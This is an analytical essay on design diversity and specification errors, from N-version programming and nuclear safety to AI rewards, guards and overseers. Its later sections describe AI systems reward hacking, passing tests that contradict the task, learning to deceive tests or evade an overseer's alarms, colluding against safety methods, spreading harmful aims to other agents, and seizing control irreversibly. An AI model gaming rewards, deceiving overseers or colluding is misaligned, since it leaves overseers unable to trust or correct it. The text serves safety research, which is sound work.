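The retry and filelock modules satisfied their own specifications, but the models made different choices from the original programmers. The pattern fits the idea that gaps in a specification produce disagreement, but it isn't conclusive, because Ding and Stevens compared each AI-written module with human expectations, not several AI-written modules with one another. YAML is also a widely used format, so the models may have known the right behaviour from their training rather than from the specification.

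A comparison with a reference program also exposed the unclear instruction about angles in the missile-launch experiment by Ron and colleagues.

Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) provide evidence in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* that models may also overlook the same things. They gave models short coding requests that did not mention certain unusual cases. One asked for a function to expand a range such as "2-5" into 2, 3, 4 and 5. Claude Opus 4.8's function sensibly rejected "5-1", but gave an obscure error instead of a clear message for "1-2-3" and for an empty input. Every model in the study made omissions of this kind.

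Another model then wrote tests to find the mistakes. Its tests caught 27 of 30 faulty programs when it had the missing rules in a plain paragraph, but only 2 when it had to plan the tests without them. Eight separate sets of tests written without the rules, taken together, still did much worse than one set written with them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the tests in the main experiments, so a mix of models from several companies might have found more. But supplying the rules also improved results considerably when models from OpenAI or Google did all the work.

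### The cost of stopping to ask

Many disagreements have nothing to do with the specification. Suppose that each of ten versions makes an unrelated mistake on 1% of inputs, and that 1 input in 1,000 involves a gap in the specification that 90% of versions misread. The versions will disagree on nearly 10% of inputs, but only about 1 disagreement in 150 will come from the gap. The others may be worth investigating as ordinary faults, but someone has to sort through them all to find the ones caused by the gap.

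Written answers are harder to compare, because two good summaries will almost never use the same words. Developers have to decide which differences matter, for example by comparing only the figures. That decision is part of the specification, and it may leave out the difference that would have revealed the problem.

Haeri and Ghelichi found that false alarms also arise when a test writer guesses missing rules. Its tests rejected 33% of the already correct programs when it had to guess, and none when it had the rules. A system that disagrees with the others may likewise have invented a requirement that nobody wants.

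People also have limited time to answer questions. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Hurried answers can introduce new errors. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a summariser that copied the opening sentences of each article. Its researchers thought this happened because raters were short of time and favoured copied text as a quick way to ensure accuracy.

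Sometimes nobody has a ready answer. For example, doctors may disagree about what a pump should do when the patient's weight is missing, or may never have considered the question. Engineers can wait for an answer during development, but a pump already in use needs a safe default until the hospital decides.

### When every system fills the gap the same way

The most serious weakness is that a gap in the objective produces no warning if every system fills it the same way. For example, all the summarisers might print 40 for the accident report because that number appears on the first page. Comparing their outputs would then reveal nothing, as in the Project on Diverse Software. Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error either.

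Agreement is still some evidence that an instruction is clear. Suppose developers consider two possibilities equally likely: either every version will read an instruction correctly, or 90% of possible versions will misread it. If ten versions agree, the probability of the second possibility falls from 50% to about 26%. But if the second possibility is instead that every version will misread the instruction, its probability stays at 50% however many versions the developers run.

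Developers can try to make differences between models more likely. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) suggests combining Chinese and American models, because text from different cultures may give them different habits. He gives no test results for this. Developers can also write stress tests for cases they think the specification has missed, but they have to think of those cases first.

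## Writing more than one specification

Comparing specifications can sometimes reveal a wrong requirement that comparing versions cannot, because all the versions follow it. If two analysts had separately interviewed the doctors about the infusion pump and each had written a specification, the second would probably have given the right limit of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Comparing the two would then have shown that at least one was wrong.

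The reasoning behind the Eckhardt–Lee model applies to documents as well as programs. If an analyst gets a requirement wrong with probability φ, two analysts working independently both get it wrong with probability φ². When φ is 2%, a single analyst gets a requirement wrong 1 time in 50, and both do 1 time in 2,500. Even then, comparing their documents exposes the problem unless their mistakes match. The drawback is that the documents will differ on nearly 4% of the requirements, and somebody has to take each difference back to the doctors.

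This calculation is invalid if the mistakes have a common source. If the doctors read the limit from a misprinted dosing table, every analyst who interviews them will write 200 mg, and φ is 1. Writing a specification twice catches only the mistakes made after the two efforts separate.

### Two specifications in a formal language

C. V. Ramamoorthy and his colleagues used this idea in a method for designing nuclear reactor safety systems. According to Knight and Leveson, the team wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, which expresses requirements as mathematical statements. They then checked mathematically whether the two were consistent, and fixed the faults they found before anyone wrote the separate programs.

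For the pump, one specification might define the dose in milligrams for a patient weighing *w* kilograms as min(*w*, 100) and the other as min(*w*, 200). These formulas differ only for weights above 100 kg. An attempt to prove them equal would fail, and a tool could give 120 kg as a counterexample, since the first formula gives 100 mg and the second 120 mg. Back-to-back testing of programs built from the two specifications would find the difference only if a test included a patient heavier than 100 kg.

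Ramamoorthy's project doesn't show how many mistakes the two specifications shared. When the team later tested its two programs, it treated an output as correct whenever the programs agreed. Avizienis expected that writing two formal specifications separately and comparing them would make specifications more dependable than existing methods could, but he presented this as a prospect for future work, not a measured result.

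### Eighteen programs from three specifications

John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis reported an experiment in 1983 that varied the specification as well as the programmers. They specified one problem in the formal algebraic language OBJ, in the semi-formal notation PDL, and in English. Programmers then wrote 18 versions from these specifications, all in the same programming language.

The researchers found 21 related faults, so using three specifications did not prevent versions from sharing mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that the experiment was not designed to test independence and cannot support statistical conclusions about it. They also object that one person wrote all three specifications, which made them independent only in syntax. Avizienis himself describes the three as "derived together". An author who believed the pump's limit was 200 mg would have written 200 mg in OBJ,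 PDL and English.

A change of notation can still expose gaps. Bishop reports that relatively formal notations reduced the faults caused by incomplete or ambiguous requirements in the two experiments with more than one specification, one of which was PODS. One likely reason is that a formal definition of the dose has to cover every permitted input, so its author is more likely to notice that nobody has decided what happens when the weight is missing. But a project can get this benefit from a single formal specification.

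Bishop himself objects that diverse specifications may not be equivalent. If one specification requires the pump to stop when the weight is missing and another requires it to assume 70 kg, the finished versions will disagree even if every programmer implements their specification correctly. He concludes that in practice developers would use one good specification method unless they could prove that their different specifications were equivalent.

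That proof would solve the problem of false disagreements, but equivalent specifications share any remaining mistakes, and programs that follow them will too. The second specification is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the first before coding starts, and there is less reason to give different teams different specifications.

A second development effort can prompt the same kind of review. The Space Shuttle had four identical main computers running IBM's software and a fifth running a separate program from Rockwell, Draper Laboratory and Intermetrics, which covered only the critical functions. *Study of Fault-Tolerant Software Technology* (Slivinski, Broglio and colleagues, 1984) reports that the backup led developers to numerous faults in both the requirements and the software. It gives no figures, so it is impossible to say how many of these an ordinary review would have found.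 The backup also caused a synchronisation fault between the two programs, which appeared before the first launch.

### Different measurements for the same danger

Functional diversity goes further than writing one requirement twice. Engineers protect against a single hazard with functions that use different measurements or physical principles, so each function needs different requirements. Bishop's example is a nuclear plant, where shutdown rods, water containing boron and a concrete containment building protect against the consequences of an accident in different ways.

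The same approach works for the sensors that trip a reactor, or shut it down automatically. Suppose a cooling failure raises both the temperature and the pressure of the coolant. One channel trips the reactor when the temperature passes its limit, and another does so when the pressure passes a separate limit. If the requirements for the first channel set the temperature limit 20 degrees too high, every version of its software will trip the reactor too late. The second channel doesn't use that limit, so it can still shut the reactor down in time.

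Either channel can trigger a shutdown on its own. This works when shutting down is safe and the accident affects both measurements early enough, but it causes more unnecessary shutdowns.

If the infusion pump delivers an opioid, which slows breathing, a breathing monitor could fill this role. It would offer some protection against the wrong limit because it would stop the pump when the patient's breathing fell below a set rate, whatever maximum dose the requirements document gave. It would not correct the 120 mg dose to 100 mg, and it would not respond to an overdose that harmed the patient without slowing breathing.

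The channels still share a hazard analysis, in which engineers identify how the system could cause harm and decide what must prevent it. If the engineers overlook a type of accident, no channel will be required to prevent it. The temperature and pressure limits may also both come from the same faulty simulation of the reactor.

Under a policy the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out in 1993, an applicant must assume that a common-mode software failure occurs during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing the same function or a different one, with documented reasons why the failure is unlikely to affect it. Accepting a different function leaves room for functional diversity. The 1993 policy doesn't depend on estimating how often versions fail together, which is sensible because that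 is hard to measure. In 2023 the Commission widened the policy to let applicants use risk assessments to justify other arrangements.

Canada's regulators required dissimilar shutdown systems too. Ray Gilbert of Atomic Energy of Canada, which designed them, told Slivinski and colleagues that nobody would use dissimilar software without this requirement. He preferred one simple, thoroughly tested version to relying on different people to program differently. His argument is persuasive for two programs that do the same job, but it is weaker against a second physical measurement, which can protect the plant even if the programmers think alike.

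### Several rewards for one goal

For AI systems, the closest counterpart to a second specification is a second source of reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests using multiple rewards as one of several possible defences against systems that exploit their reward functions. The rewards could be different physical implementations of the same formula or different proxies for the same informal goal. Different implementations resemble ordinary design diversity, because a mistake in the formula would affect all of them, while different proxies are closer to functional diversity.

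They mentioned ways to combine the rewards, including taking the average or the minimum, and warned that some bad behaviours might affect all the rewards in a correlated way. The proposal was brief and included no experiment.

Suppose a company checks its summariser in three ways. Raters give each summary a mark, a program checks that every figure in it matches the report, and a written rule requires it to keep the report's caveats. For the report on the pain treatment, the results might be:

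| Summary | Raters' mark | Figures match | Caveats kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Overconfident | 9 | Yes | No |
| Vague, with no findings | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The ratings alone favour the overconfident summary, and the two checks alone cannot separate the cautious summary from the vague one. If the company rejects every summary that fails a check and then picks the one with the highest rating, it gets the cautious one. If it instead adds one point to the rating for each check passed, the overconfident summary wins by 10 to 8. So using rewards from different sources helps only if they are combined in a way that lets one overrule another. The company also has to think of overconfidence before it can write the rule about caveats, just as reactor engineers have to think of an accident before they can choose a measurement that reveals it.

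Researchers at OpenAI tested a combination of this kind in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). An AI grader scored responses against written rules, such as a rule that refusals should not be judgemental, and the researchers added these scores to those of a reward model trained to value helpfulness. The language model trained on the combined scores achieved 97.1 on a measure that balances safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. This is good evidence that written rules can convey some requirements better than ratings do. It is weaker evidence about protection against wrong specifications, because the rules and the evaluation were based on the same safety policy.

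The Chinese company DeepSeek combined exact checks with reward models when it trained its R1 model, released in 2025. The checks scored answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and the reward models scored more general answers. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The exact checks gave little protection against this because they applied to different tasks, and two rewards provide redundancy only when both score the same behaviour.

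Exact checks can also be wrong. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, models from several companies passed tests that contradicted the written task. A second reward could have helped by checking the solutions against the task description instead of repeating the tests.

### A simpler safeguard with its own requirements

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that the safeguard should be entirely separate from the AI system. Testing alone would take about 115,000 years to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Makers of conventional safety-critical software can reduce the testing needed because they understand in detail how the software works, but nobody understands large AI models well enough to do the same.

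They therefore recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI component and adding a guard, a simpler component that monitors it and can intervene. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a given area. An AI system flies the aircraft. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft leaves the area.

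The guard does not need a correct description of the AI system's task. If the designers reward the AI for short flight times and it learns to cut across forbidden airspace, the guard will still turn the aircraft back, because its requirements cover only the boundary. A second AI pilot trained on the same reward would probably take the same shortcut.

For more complex systems, Bloomfield and Rushby propose using the same layers as nuclear plants. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

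In a self-driving car, the main AI system might identify an obstacle as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. A simple emergency system would detect only an unidentified obstacle and brake hard. A second AI system, designed for safety, could change lanes before the emergency system had to act. Each system would meet its own requirements, so this is another form of Bishop's problem of specifications that are not equivalent. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that engineers must design the layers together, so that harmless differences do not keep interrupting the system.

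The greater difficulty is that a guard often needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A guard that checks the car's planned movements against traffic rules cannot protect a pedestrian whom the perception system has missed. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same perception software would have had the same wrong information.

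Separate measurements can reduce this dependence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, describe a modified golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar, a sensor that uses laser light. When two channels disagree, there is no majority to settle which is right. The engineers trusted the lidar more and used the camera as a check, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge weakens the benefit of having both. The arrangement would fail if the lidar was wrong and the camera was right.

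The guard and the AI system also depend on the same hazard analysis. A guard that prevents collisions is not required to keep clear of fire engines, yet San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services. Bloomfield and Rushby describe hazard analysis as an inexact science in which even the best methods can miss hazards.

They consider it more feasible for an AI system with one specific function than for a general-purpose language model, whose designers would have to consider everything people might ask it to do. The summariser is somewhere in between. A conventional program can check a summary's figures against the report, but checking whether the summary keeps the report's caveats requires understanding language. The guard for that requirement would probably be another AI model, which may have learned the same tendency to write confident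 prose.

### Specifications written by language models

Writing a formal specification takes skilled people a long time, so writing two is expensive. Language models can now produce them in minutes. In *LLM2Alloy* (2026), Rashid and Malik had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two specifications for each of two Python libraries, one from the library's documentation and one from its source code. The specifications were in Alloy, a formal language that distinguishes conditions to check from facts to assume. The model then turned each specification into tests, which Rashid and Malik ran on the library.

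One of the libraries, Flipper, lets developers switch features of their software on and off by name. According to its documentation, each switch has a unique name. The specification from the documentation included uniqueness as a condition to check, while the one from the code assumed it. This difference pointed to a fault in the code, which never checked whether a name was already in use. A test from the documentation's specification showed that the library accepted a duplicate name. The tests from the code's specification all passed because they assumed that names were unique.

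Rashid and Malik also asked the model to write tests directly from the documentation. It produced 37 tests in each of three attempts, none of which covered duplicate names. This suggests that writing a formal specification first made the model state a requirement it would otherwise have missed.

For the second library, Cerberus, the specification written from the code was more useful. It covered the length of lists as well as text, which led to two additional tests, and the library passed them all. Two libraries are too few to show how often the method works. GPT-4o also wrote every specification, so a misreading typical of that model could have appeared in both specifications for a library.

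Flipper's result depended on keeping the two sources apart. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model sees the requirement and the code together. They used 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these, 903 gave wrong answers, but the models were not told which. Three models wrote a formal specification for each program, and a verification tool tried to prove that the program met it.

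When a program is wrong, a specification that is faithful to the requirement should make the proof fail. The pump's required limit is 100 mg but its code uses 200 mg, so a specification with the 100 mg limit should make the proof fail. If a model writing the specification copies 200 mg from the code, the tool can prove that the faulty program is correct.

The three models made 2,709 attempts at specifying faulty programs, and the tool accepted the program in 185 of them. Wang and colleagues classed 111 of these 185 specifications as misled, meaning they described the program's faulty behaviour, and the other 74 as too weak to exclude it. Only about a quarter of all attempts produced a specification they judged faithful to the requirement. They made these judgements automatically by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human analysts' judgements, so the exact numbers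 are uncertain.

An accepted program was also weaker evidence than it might seem. The tool accepted 18.5% of the correct programs and 6.8% of the faulty ones. If a developer had equal numbers of each, about 27% of the programs that passed would be faulty:

6.8 / (18.5 + 6.8) ≈ 0.27.

Hiding the code would prevent a model from copying the code's faults, but it makes the proof harder because a proof needs details of how the program works, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. When the models saw the requirement and the outline of a function, but not its code, the tool could verify 9.3% of the correct programs, compared with 22.7% when the models saw only the code.

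Wang and colleagues tried a compromise in which the model first worked out the required result from the requirement alone and then saw the code. The number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose only from 676 to 680. Several rounds of repair raised it to 799, or 29.5% of attempts, although the strongest model did slightly worse after the repairs. The order of the steps probably matters less than whether the model can revise the required result after seeing the code. A developer could lock that result beforehand and let the code affect only the details of the proof.

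### Mistakes and disagreements about aims

When two specifications differ, it is natural to assume that one contains a mistake. *Software Fault-Tolerance* (Simcox, 1988), a memorandum for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, notes that the usual model of computer failure "begs the issue of obtaining an authoritative specification" by which to recognise an error. Simcox assumed that one existed. That assumption is reasonable for the pump's dose limit, because all the doctors want 100 mg and will confirm it when asked.

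The missing weight may be different, because doctors could disagree about what the pump should do. One might want it to stop, because an overdose could kill the patient. Another might want it to assume 70 kg, because stopping would leave the patient in severe pain. If two analysts each interviewed a different one of these doctors, their specifications could differ even though both recorded the doctor's wishes perfectly. Comparing the specifications would reveal the difference, but no further checking could show which was correct.

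Combining the specifications does not resolve the disagreement either. A pump that gave half the standard dose would satisfy neither doctor. A vote among ten specifications would depend on how many doctors of each opinion the analysts happened to interview. The same problem affects reward models when developers treat every disagreement between raters as noise. Some raters may have marked an answer carelessly, but others may want something different. Averaging their marks gives the majority's preference, even though nobody decided that it should prevail.

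Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI system that must avoid offensive material without restricting free speech. They observe that people have always had to manage such conflicts but have seldom had to write down their choices as explicitly as they must in a system's requirements.

The Flipper result may contain a conflict of this kind. The documentation requires names to be unique, but the sentence that Rashid and Malik quote does not specify whether a second switch with the same name should cause an error or replace the first. They proposed raising an error but had not yet asked the library's maintainers.

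Asking the people concerned usually distinguishes the two cases. If the doctors look at both documents and agree that one is wrong, the analyst made a mistake. If each doctor defends a different document, the hospital has to decide who has the authority to choose.

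## Several AI systems acting side by side

A vote, a guard or an acceptance test gives engineers one place to stop a bad decision. AI systems that act side by side may have no such place, because each can act without waiting for the others. Whether diversity helps depends on what each system can do alone, and in some arrangements diversity increases the risk.

### Three arrangements

Suppose three AI systems run a chemical plant, and each might pursue a harmful aim, such as raising output by letting the pressure climb too high. If a valve opens only when all three systems request it, harm requires all three to pursue that aim. If the plant uses a majority vote, harm requires two. If each system controls its own valve, a single system pursuing that aim can cause harm.

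With *p* = 0.1 and independent systems, the three probabilities of harm are

*p*³ = 0.1%, 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 2.8% and 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 27.1%.

Now suppose that half of each system's 10% risk comes from one shared specification error, such as a reward that measures output but not pressure. With probability 5%, the error takes effect and all three systems pursue the harmful aim. Otherwise, each system pursues it independently with probability *q*. Since each system's total risk is still 10%, 0.05 + 0.95*q* = 0.10, so *q* is about 5.3%. The probability that all three are harmful is then 0.05 + 0.95*q*³, and the other figures follow in the same way.

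| Harm requires | Independent systems | Half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three systems | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

Each column adds up to 30% because the probabilities that at least one, at least two and all three systems are harmful always add up to the average number of harmful systems, which is 0.3. A shared cause makes the systems more likely to be harmful together but doesn't change that average, so any increase in the total of the first two rows is matched by an equal decrease in the third.

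When all three systems have to agree, harm occurs only if all three fail at once. The shared error can make them fail together, so the risk cannot fall below 5% however many systems the plant adds. When any one system can do harm, the shared error slightly reduces the risk, because failures that would have happened on separate occasions now happen on the same one. But those occasions may be worse, because when all three systems are harmful, none is left to raise an alarm. With the shared error, this happens in about 1 in 4 of the cases where any system is harmful, compared with fewer than 1 in 200 when the systems are independent.

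Adding systems lowers the chance that all of them are harmful but raises the chance that at least one is. If ten independent systems each have a 10% chance of being harmful, the chance that all are harmful is 1 in 10 billion, while the chance that at least one is harmful is 65%.

A rule that requires agreement protects only against harmful actions. If all three systems must agree before the plant shuts down in an emergency, a single harmful system can prevent the shutdown. The relevant risk is then the 27.1% chance that at least one system is harmful, rather than the 0.1% chance that all three are. The calculations also assume that harmful systems have the same aim. Three systems with different harmful aims might never request the same valve. Requiring agreement would then be safer than the table indicates, but separate control would be no safer.

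### When systems influence one another

Avizienis's rules for N-version programming required the programming teams to work separately because one conversation could spread a mistake to several versions. Communication between AI systems can do more damage, since a harmful system may persuade or instruct the others.

Suppose that the three systems start independent, but that whenever at least one has the harmful aim, each of the others has a 50% chance of adopting it. The probability that all three are harmful rises from 0.1% to 7.5%, and the probability that at least two are harmful rises from 2.8% to 21.0%. The probability that at least one is harmful stays at 27.1%, because the aim can spread only from a system that already has it. Unlike the shared error, this influence also raises each system's probability of being harmful above 10%.

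Well-behaved systems can also influence harmful ones. If two well-behaved systems can talk a single harmful one out of its aim half the time, the probability that at least one remains harmful falls from 27.1% to about 15%. The effect of communication therefore depends on which systems are more persuasive, which developers would have to test.

They also have to make sure that the systems really are separate. If supposedly isolated agents can write to the same files, for example, one can pass its aim or its mistakes to the others, and a calculation that assumes independence no longer applies.

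### The case for a varied population

Some researchers want AI systems to influence one another. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (April 2026) announced a paper that proposes a population of competing AI systems, none of which can dominate. If one starts to behave harmfully, the others are meant to counterbalance it.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic neurodivergence" to mean deliberately giving AI agents different objectives. One agent might try to produce the best outcomes, another to follow moral rules and a third to find the truth. This protects against a wrong specification better than training several systems on the same objective, because a mistake in one agent's objective need not appear in the others'.

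Their argument starts from a theorem that no general method can predict whether an AI agent's behaviour will settle down. The proof is in the paper's *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* and has four steps:

1. Take any computer program and any input to it.
2. Build an AI agent that runs this program in the background. The agent's answers become constant if the program eventually stops, and keep changing if it never does.
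3. A method that could tell, for every agent, whether its answers settle could therefore tell whether any program stops.
4. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so no method can do it for every agent.

The theorem of Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues rules out a single method that works for all possible agents. It doesn't establish their conclusion that perfect alignment is impossible, because developers need only check the agents they build, and some agents, such as one that answers "no" to everything, are easy to predict. An agent could also settle on a harmful answer, so settling down doesn't make it safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves a more relevant result, that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always satisfy a function that judges its outputs. This theorem is also about arbitrary systems,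 and the paper's analysis mostly doesn't cover errors in specifying the goal.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a population over a single system, because a group of interacting agents is itself a computation and the same proof applies to it. The supplement claims that steering an AI system is impossible for the same reason, although the proposal relies on agents steering one another.

The argument for diversity rests on a separate claim in the supplement that the probability of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, "assuming orthogonal objectives". This claim applies when harm requires every system to fail, and it assumes that the failures are independent. If each agent has a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the probability that all *n* do is 0.1*ⁿ*, but with the shared error it never falls below 5%. The supplement does not derive independence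 from the difference in objectives, and different objectives don't guarantee it. An agent that maximises crop yields and one that maximises steel output have unrelated goals, yet both might drain the river that a town depends on. If one agent can do serious harm alone, the relevant probability is also that at least one turns harmful, rather than that all of them do.

In a 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, the same team stated the exponential claim and said it would test it with current models. The team ran ten debates on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth. Commercial models, including now-old versions of ChatGPT and Claude, debated with a human expert who tried to provoke them. Open models debated among themselves, and two of them, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to argue for extreme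 or contrary positions. Each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns, and the debates produced 1,029 comments in all.

When a program grouped the comments by meaning, the commercial models' comments formed at most five groups at a time, while the open models' formed more than 12. The open models also changed their opinions more often, according to an index that weighted meaning at 40%, emotional tone at 30% and the complexity of the text at 30%. An agent that repeated its position more angrily would therefore have scored as less stable. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that the open models formed a more resilient population.

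The experiment shows that these open models produced more varied opinions under these conditions. It doesn't test the exponential claim, which would require varying the number of agents and measuring how often all of them became harmful. The comparison is also uneven, because one side had two AI provocateurs and the other had one human. According to the supplement, this is a likely reason for the open models' greater variation.

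A group of agents with varied opinions is not necessarily resilient either. The two provocateurs made more comments that favoured harming people, and they shifted other agents' opinions. King's College London argues that the commercial models' rigidity would make them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. That is plausible, but agents that are open to correction may be just as open to harmful influence. The reported results measure how far provocative agents shifted the others, not how often well-behaved agents corrected a harmful one.

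The supplement suggests that some of the similarity between models may come from shared biases in their training data. Giving the models different roles in a prompt would not remove those biases.

### Using one AI system to check another

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objects to relying on AI systems to control one another. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he compares it to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He applies the objection to using one AI to oversee another, having two AIs debate, and using a partly trustworthy AI to help design the next one. The objection is strongest when people need an AI overseer because they cannot spot the problems themselves. They will then also fail to notice when the overseer is wrong.

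Engineers can reply that computers have checked other computers for decades. A simple program can often verify a plan that only a complicated program could produce, and a small circuit can restart a frozen processor. If an AI system is harmful 10% of the time and its overseer misses 10% of the harm, harm gets through 1% of the time, provided the two fail independently. If half of each failure rate comes from a shared error, harm gets through 5.3% of the time.

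One suggestion in the discussion of *Godzilla Strategies* is to use hundreds or thousands of weak safeguards. A hundred safeguards that each catch 5% of harmful actions would together catch 99.4% if they worked independently, but only 5% if they all caught the same ones. Wentworth's position is narrower than his comparison suggests. He says he mainly objects to using one AI to protect against another as the primary means of alignment, and he accepts that much better tools for understanding AI systems might give such a strategy a decent chance.

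An AI overseer's failures can be hard to see. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk assessor distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. An overseer that shares the main system's blind spot is like the flat spare, because its failure doesn't show while nothing dangerous is happening.

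Training can also turn evident failures into hidden ones. If developers catch a model deceiving a test and then train it to pass, they may teach it to deceive more skilfully. The same could happen if they repeatedly trained a model to avoid its overseer's alarms. Random hardware faults don't adapt to the checks on them, but a model can learn to avoid detection, so a calculation based on past failure rates may be far too optimistic. According to the essay, safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of how accidents happen, while AI companies have benchmarks. Nobody has comparable data to show whether the 10% in the chemical plant should be 1% or 50%.

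Developers can at least limit what an overseer can do. If a harmful overseer can only shut down the other system, it can cause needless shutdowns or fail to act, but it can't open a valve in the plant that system runs. An overseer that can also run the plant is another system that can do harm on its own.

### Whether alignment methods fail together

The same problem arises when developers rely on several methods of making one AI system safe. Dung and Mai treat these methods as layers of protection, so that harm requires every layer to fail. With ten independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, the combined risk is 1 in 10 billion. With perfectly correlated layers, it stays at 10%. To see which is closer to the truth, they compared seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail:

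- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the method or accept weaker performance.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: a system starts pretending early in its development to share people's goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to defeat the method.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas.
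- Evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- Generalisation: what a system learns from safety training carries over to new situations in a dangerous way.

| Method | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People's judgements guide training | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
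| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI judges outputs by written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Representation engineering | Developers alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
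| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides a task among weaker AIs, which then learn from the result | Cost, generalisation |

Dung and Mai were unsure whether cost would defeat debate, and whether capability or collusion would defeat Scientist AI.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven conditions and differ only on collusion, so combining all three may add much less protection than the number of layers suggests. They are also the cheapest to use with today's models. Debate and representation engineering overlap only on generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on using them together, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in practice.

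Dung and Mai based these entries on judgement rather than measurement, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory". Their discussion doesn't always match the table. For example, they warn in the discussion that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but in the table they mark it as prone to neither. The entries also don't include probabilities, and two methods may both be vulnerable to deception without failing against the same deceptive system.

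The seven conditions do not include a wrong specification. Under that condition, RLHF and RLAIF could differ more than the table suggests, because RLHF takes its specification from people's ratings and RLAIF takes its from written principles. A mistake in the ratings may not appear in the principles, or the reverse, unless both are based on the same mistaken policy.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose a company's current method fails 10% of the time. Adding a second method that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first one does, reduces the combined risk to 5%. Adding a method that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, reduces it to 2%.

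### Engineering without a full specification

Both layers and overseers need some statement of what counts as failure. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm, asks what happens when nobody can write one. The piece is partly a reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject safety practices from other fields and had urged researchers to write detailed specifications hundreds of pages long.

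According to Byrnes, engineers who build things that must not fail begin by understanding exactly what the thing should do and where it will operate. They model it, from the tolerances of its parts to its overall performance, and add redundancy where the models show a need for it. They then compare detailed test measurements with the models' predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something nobody had considered. A sensor suits this approach, since engineers can state what it must measure, how often and with how much error.

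Byrnes contrasts this with asking an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as a highly able person, to found and run a company as successful as Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Much of such an AI's value would come from doing things its owners had not thought of, so they could not specify its correct actions in advance.

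Byrnes still considers engineers' practices relevant. Some of his former colleagues built an instrument for a spacecraft that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where it had to work the first time. He expects powerful AI to face a similar test when it first has a chance to take control irreversibly, and he regards the same practices as the minimum for passing it. The specification would probably have to describe the AI's motives rather than its actions, and Byrnes admits that he doesn't know how to write or test such a specification.

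One reply is to specify only what the AI must not do, starting with the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI bound by the letter of a list would find loopholes, while one that reliably followed its spirit would need no list beyond "Don't do bad things." Byrnes is right that a longer list doesn't by itself make an AI follow it, but dismisses lists too quickly. People who want an AI to respect the spirit of a rule may disagree about what that requires, and a written list can settle some of those disagreements.

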